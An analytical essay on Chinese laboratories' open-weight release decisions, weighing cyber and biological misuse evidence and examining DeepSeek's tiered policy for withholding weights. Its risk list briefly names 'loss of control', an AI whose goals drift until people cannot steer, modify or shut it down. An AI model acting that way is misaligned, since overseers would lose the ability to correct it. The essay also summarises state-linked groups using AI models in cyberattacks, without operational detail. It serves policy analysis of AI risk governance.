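Defenders of open weights can point out that criminals and spies abuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, and that the AI had done most of the work. TeamT5 found another group using Claude Code inside a Taiwanese technology company. According to NDTV, a small firm that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. ARTEX isn't tied to DeepSeek either. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the framework's documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

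These cases show that keeping a model closed does not make it safe. They also mean that open weights add less risk than they otherwise would, since some attackers can use closed models instead. But Anthropic discovered the Claude Code campaign of 2025 because it could see how people were using its model. It banned the accounts and warned the victims, and could have done neither if the group had been running a downloaded copy. Closed models therefore have the advantage that a host can sometimes detect abuse. The size of that advantage depends on how often hosts do so, which nobody outside the companies knows.

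A stronger reply is that attackers will get capable tools whatever the Chinese laboratories do. If DeepSeek never published another file, existing copies of V4-Pro would still work and developers elsewhere would still release models. Such releases are hard to reverse. ARTEX's developer, for example, withdrew the original code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate and there is now a commercial edition. The need for skilled operators also still limits the number of attacks. Google's threat researchers told iTnews that they had no evidence of hacking without a human in control.

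The reply that attackers would get the same help anyway works well for a model that is no better at attacks than those already available. Withholding such a model would deprive honest users of it while hindering attackers almost not at all. The reply works badly for a model with a new ability, because attackers may otherwise have to wait half a year for that ability, and defenders can repair many systems in that time. A developer who relies on this reply therefore has to test how its model's dangerous abilities compare with those of the best model already published. Chinese firms have seldom made such tests public.

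### Biology

There is less evidence on biological harm, but the possible harm is greater. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that, in tests, models outperform experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment has failed. Open models have much of this knowledge too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on a test of practical virology, compared with a human average of 22.6 per cent, according to *Red Lines*.

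Making a pathogen takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as correct text, including the ability to notice when a culture looks wrong. The best evidence on whether a model can make up for missing experience is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work needed to construct a virus.

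Access to language models had no statistically significant effect on whether people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent, but even this was not statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

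The trial's result supports the reply that biological harm needs more than text. The effect was much smaller than anyone would have predicted from the question tests alone. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed an important effect. If the models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of producing a statistically significant difference. The trial also tested beginners, and a model might do more for someone with a biology degree who lacks one particular skill.

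The trial's models are also out of date. Participants used models available in mid-2025, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released that December. Anyone can now download GLM-5.2, which is probably better than the trial's models, and run it without a hosted service's filters. General tests cannot show whether it is better at guiding a beginner through hands-on work.

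Models have been shown to materially help with cyberattacks on weakly defended targets and to help skilled operators work faster. Whether they materially help with biological weapons remains unproven. Mistakes are also harder to fix in biology, because a vaccine takes months and has to reach people one at a time, while a supplier can repair a software flaw within days. A developer might therefore reasonably publish a model that slightly helps hackers but withhold one on much weaker evidence that it helps a novice grow a virus. Repeating the laboratory trial with a 2026 open-weight model and enough people to detect a doubling would do more to resolve the uncertainty about biological weapons than another set of virology questions.

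## The conditions Chinese firms now set for releasing weights

Between August and December 2026, five of the Chinese companies that publish weights limited what they release. Z.ai delayed a model, Tencent and Moonshot each weakened a model before releasing it, Alibaba withheld its flagship's weights, and DeepSeek specified when it would withhold weights. Some of these steps are much bigger concessions to critics of open weights than others, and safety doesn't explain all of them.

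### Z.ai's short delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it held back the weights. It said it would publish them in about two weeks, after finishing its security assessments and strengthening its safeguards, according to The Standard. Until then, only selected launch partners could use the model. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said that as far as he knew, Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

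Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August. The delay after the announcement therefore lasted 17 days at most. Suppose Z.ai reported a flaw on the day of the announcement, the supplier fixed it at once, and Z.ai published the weights 14 days later. A customer that takes 30 days to install fixes would still have had the flaw for 16 days after the weights were released.

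Z.ai also described several layers of protection designed to tell attacks apart from legitimate work such as fixing bugs, teaching and authorised security testing. Most of them work only on its own service.

| Protection | On Z.ai's service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of risky requests | Yes | Only if whoever runs the copy adds it |
| Monitoring of the model's work | Yes | Only if whoever runs the copy adds it |
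| Training to reject malicious tasks | Yes | Yes, until someone trains it away |
| Sensitive functions for verified users only | Yes | No, unless Z.ai removed those functions from the weights |

A company can restrict who uses a function on its own service, but everyone who downloads a model's weights gets all the abilities they contain. Z.ai could have published a weaker version than the one it hosts, but outside tests give little sign that it did. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and the model refused none of the tasks in Irregular's attack scenarios. The "trusted access" programme therefore restricts Z.ai's own customers much more than it restricts people who run the model themselves.

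The two-week delay was still a concession, because Z.ai had said that openness protects defenders and now accepted that defenders would be safer if it waited before giving everyone the model.

### Weaker models and a closed flagship

Tencent reduced the cyber functions of Hy4 before releasing it in early November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Ding and Anderson, recent models from Tencent, Moonshot and Alibaba are worse at cyberattacks and better at cyber defense.

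Removing an ability can protect people better than training a model to refuse, because users can undo the refusal training. If the developer leaves attack material out of the training data, the model learns less about carrying out attacks. A hacker would then have to teach the model, which takes suitable examples, computing power and some expertise. Li Xiaojian, the founder of the testing company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such material was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness". He added that no existing method removes the risk completely.

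Ding and Anderson give no scores from before and after the cuts, so it is unclear how much ability the companies removed. Colville reports that a new Moonshot model nearly matched Mythos 5 despite such cuts, which is a reason to doubt that they removed much. General programming skill may explain the result, since repairing a flaw and exploiting it both require understanding the same code.

Weakening a model's ability to attack need not hurt defenders much if they mainly want help with work such as Hugging Face's log analysis. Professional testers lose more, because they often build a working attack to prove that a flaw is real.

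Alibaba went further and released its flagship, Qwen4-Max, without weights, although as recently as August it had published the weights of even the largest version of Qwen3.8. It still releases the weights of smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. That model accepts images as well as text and can take in about a million tokens at once. Its name indicates that it has 35 billion parameters, of which about three billion are used for each token.

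### Safety, money and regulation

Three kinds of reason could explain these decisions, and the dates help to separate them. The cuts to Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro came within weeks of October's draft export controls and closely match the proposed ban on exporting attack tools. They are also consistent with a warning from Tencent's chief AI scientist that models would soon be able to do real harm. Safety and regulation both gave the companies reason to make these cuts, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. The draft was not yet in force, so it did not legally require the cuts.

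Regulation explains Z.ai's delay less well, because the delay came two months before the draft, although Beijing was already considering limits. Z.ai may also have had a commercial motive, since for two weeks it was the only company that could sell access to a much-discussed model.

Money is the most likely reason Alibaba kept the Qwen4-Max weights closed. It was already keeping some models closed well before the draft, and a closed flagship brings in API fees that it would otherwise share with rival hosts. Regulation would be another reason if the model is large enough to need a licence. Safety is the weakest explanation, because Alibaba had also reduced its recent models' ability to carry out attacks. If it thinks the Qwen4-Max weights are still too dangerous to publish, it should say what danger remains.

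The government's reasons also differ from the critics'. Charles Li, chief analyst at TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly regards these capabilities as "strategic assets". An export control keeps such assets inside China but doesn't stop a hacking group that already works for the Chinese state.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed statement by a Chinese firm of when it would withhold weights. The company posted a summary in the transparency section of its website on the evening of 3 December. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reports that the file was gone by the next day and describes its contents from copies that users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may have been revising the text or reconsidering the policy, so it is uncertain whether the rules are in force.

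DeepSeek opens the document by saying that it remains committed to open weights and does not regard openness as a risk in itself. It argues that published weights speed up research and economic innovation, and let outsiders examine a model and verify how it behaves. Users who run a model themselves can keep control of their data, adapt the model's defences to their needs and depend less on a single provider.

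This is a stronger safety argument than DeepSeek had made before. In its earlier document for users, DeepSeek claimed only that people who understand a model will use it better. The policy includes the inspection argument and parts of the arguments from defender access and dispersal of power. The same document also contains the company's first conditions for withholding weights.

DeepSeek's account of danger has changed too. The earlier document called the technology neutral and gave examples such as privacy and copyright. The policy concerns "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm from powerful abilities that people can use for good or ill, and it covers four areas:

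- **Cyberattacks:** whether the model could carry out attacks on a large scale.
- **Chemical and biological risks:** whether it makes such weapons easier to design, develop, obtain, release or use.
- **Harmful manipulation:** whether it could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or sway someone who makes important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** whether its goals could drift until people can no longer reliably steer it, modify it or shut it down.

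DeepSeek's policy separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that a model able to deceive may have no inclination to. DeepSeek therefore plans to test ability, tendency, and how well its protections work, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). For an open release, the tests of ability should count most, because a user can retrain a well-behaved model to behave badly.

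When DeepSeek considers releasing a model's weights, it tests the model without service-level safeguards. It also decides on each release channel separately, so approval for the hosted service does not authorise publication of the weights. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) quotes the company as writing that the question is rarely whether to release a model, but through which channel and under what conditions.

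DeepSeek assigns each model a tier in each of the four areas by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and with a frontier reference model. The Chinese accounts describe the reference model as one offered through controlled channels.

| Tier | Model's ability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the ordinary safety assessments |
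| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protective measures and committee approval, with a staged release considered |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis shows a sufficient safety margin, which the company documents internally |

A red line is a level of risk that the company considers unacceptable. At L3, DeepSeek has to show that the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all protective measures, stays far enough below that line. If it cannot, it may pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* adds that L2 models may be released in stages. Z.ai's two weeks with launch partners are a small precedent for this.

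An ethics committee of at least seven people supervises all this. Its members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* confirms that the committee must approve weight releases at both L2 and L3. It also receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents.

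DeepSeek promises to repeat its assessments during training, at deployment and at major updates, and to investigate if a model's safety results worsen.

### One model through the tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has a new model that beats the best open model at cyberattacks, trails it in biology and matches the frontier in manipulation. The scores below are invented.

| Area | Best open model | New model | Frontier model | Tier |
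|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 60 | 70 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological risks | 50 | 45 | 65 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 55 | 72 | 72 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 35 | 50 | L1 |

The new model averages 55.5, between the best open model's 51.25 and the frontier model's 66.75. Ranking it by this average would put it in L2 and miss the problem with manipulation. Inc. Russia reports that under DeepSeek's rule, matching the frontier in a single area is enough to trigger the L3 restrictions.

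Biology and loss of control would not delay the release if the model passed the ordinary assessments. The cyber result would require a red-line analysis, protective measures and the committee's approval. For manipulation, DeepSeek would also have to show a safety margin. The analysis must consider where people would run the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. For example, staff might ask whether a political group could use private copies to hold a million personal conversations with voters, and how much more effective those would be than the messages it can already send.

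If DeepSeek found a sufficient safety margin, the committee could approve releasing the weights for download. Otherwise, the staff could retrain the model to be less persuasive. If its manipulation score fell from 72 to 65, manipulation would move to L2 and the safety-margin rule would no longer apply. DeepSeek could also sell access to the original model through its API if that model passed the separate assessment for API access. The company could then watch for coordinated campaigns and close the accounts behind them.

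### Tiers that move with competitors

The same model can change tier without anyone altering it. If an American company releases a closed model that scores 85 in manipulation, DeepSeek's model falls from L3 to L2. If another company then publishes an open model that scores 75 in both manipulation and cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model falls to L1 everywhere.

There is a good reason for part of this apparent loophole. Withholding a model protects hardly anybody when anyone can already download a more persuasive one. The comparison with open models therefore reflects marginal risk, the risk that a release would add. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy from an American non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a similar comparison. Its duty to guard unreleased weights applies only to models at least as capable as some open-weight model already on the market, presumably because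 a thief gains little by stealing anything worse.

The comparison with closed models is harder to defend. The American company can still filter requests and ban users after it releases its closed model. DeepSeek's model would remain 17 points more persuasive than anything people could download and run unobserved, so publishing it would be almost as dangerous as before. Yet DeepSeek would no longer have to meet the L3 condition. The red-line analysis and the committee might still stop the release at L2, but I would keep the L3 condition until an open model reached the same level.

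Comparing only the models' abilities also leaves out price, one of TeamT5's explanations for hackers' preference for DeepSeek's models over Kimi K3. A new model could score below K3 and qualify for L1, but still make attacks easier because it costs a tenth as much to run. DeepSeek's ordinary safety assessments might identify this risk, but the published accounts of the policy do not mention price.

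The result also depends on which tests the company chooses. If Z.ai had used DeepSeek's tiers with Mythos 5 as the frontier model, GLM-5.3 would have reached L3 on the test of reproducing known flaws and L2 on the test of turning flaws into attacks. A company that wanted to release the weights could choose the second test. The simplest safeguard would be to count the highest tier a model reaches on any serious test.

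The tiers have no fixed ceiling. If several companies adopt the same rule, the least careful one sets the level below which the others may publish with only ordinary checks, and that level can keep rising. An absolute limit, such as a ban on releasing any model shown to help beginners grow a dangerous virus, would stop this regardless of what competitors had done. DeepSeek's red lines could serve as such a limit, but only L2 and L3 models must undergo the analysis that applies them.

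### Who checks the safety margin

DeepSeek bases its red lines on version 2.0 of the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 counts five red lines across the four areas. DeepSeek deserves credit for using limits that other people wrote, since outsiders can apply the same ones. But DeepSeek's staff decide whether a model stays below them.

The margin can be written as a subtraction:

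safety margin = red line − residual risk

Calculating it would require both quantities in the same unit, and nobody has a reliable unit for the risk that a chatbot helps start an epidemic. Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that the red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. I don't think this is a fault in itself, because waiting for exact thresholds would mean having no red lines for years, but it makes the choice of experts important. If the committee had one member from management and one from each of the six teams, safety staff would hold one seat in seven, and the committee does not have to invite an outsider.

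DeepSeek owes much of its popularity to open weights, so its managers may want to find that a model has enough margin. They also stand to gain from finding the opposite, because companies that cannot download the best model would have to rent it. Inc. Russia notes that this would make customers more dependent on DeepSeek's own service, although they could switch to open models from other suppliers. When DeepSeek withholds a model, the public will want to know whether it did so for safety or commercial reasons.

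The evidence would be in a written record that DeepSeek keeps private. Staff would have to write down their reasons before the release, and investigators could ask for the record after an accident, but customers and independent researchers could not check it.

Open weights partly make up for this, because anyone can test a published model and dispute the tier DeepSeek gave it. In Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, the chief executive of Fangcun AI, which tested DeepSeek's 4.1 version, says that open-weight models give outsiders more opportunity for such scrutiny. But outsiders have neither the weights nor the record when DeepSeek withholds a model, and if it publishes one by mistake, they can report their findings only after people have downloaded it. DeepSeek could reduce both problems by letting a group such as Fangcun or Concordia AI test L3 candidates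 and read the record before it decides whether to release them.

No outside body enforces the policy. 刘 doubts that companies will keep self-imposed promises when safety conflicts with profit. The same doubt applies to closed developers, which also set many of their own limits. Anthropic, for instance, voluntarily postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. But a closed developer can at least withdraw a model it misjudged.

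Anthropic wants the law to require safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. In its position on open-weight models, it writes that whether open models are riskier "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Anthropic sells closed models and would benefit if testing kept strong free rivals off the market. Still, its proposal and DeepSeek's policy both base decisions on tests, and they differ mainly in who makes the final decision.

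China's government could fill the gap with its proposed export licences, but only if officials checked each model for dangerous abilities and sometimes refused a licence.

### What the conditions concede

Conditional release is compatible with much of the Chinese case for openness. A company can believe that outside inspection makes most models safer and still think a few models should stay closed. A company that delays release concedes only that defenders benefit from a head start. One that removes attack skills concedes that some abilities should not spread, but it still leaves people free to inspect and adapt everything else.

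DeepSeek concedes more in its rule for L3 models. It normally publishes the weights of L1 models but not those of L3 models, and anyone at DeepSeek who wants to publish an L3 model has to show that doing so is safe enough. If the benefits of outside inspection and repair outweighed the danger of misuse at every level of ability, the case for publishing would be strongest for the most capable models, where faults matter most. DeepSeek has in effect judged that, at the frontier, the danger of misuse outweighs those benefits unless an analysis shows otherwise.

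I think the policy refines the claim for ordinary models and abandons it, as a general rule, for the most capable ones. It makes an exception for a frontier model with a proven margin, but the argument for publishing that model would then rest on evidence that it is safe, and no longer on the idea that publication makes models safe.

The rule may rarely apply at first, because open models still trail the best closed ones in cybersecurity, and most DeepSeek releases would fall into L1 or L2 in that area. It would begin to matter if DeepSeek caught up, as it is trying to do.

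The L3 rule also conflicts with Tang Jie's argument for dispersing power. If DeepSeek reaches the frontier and cannot show a margin, it will be one of the few companies with such a model and will decide who may use it.
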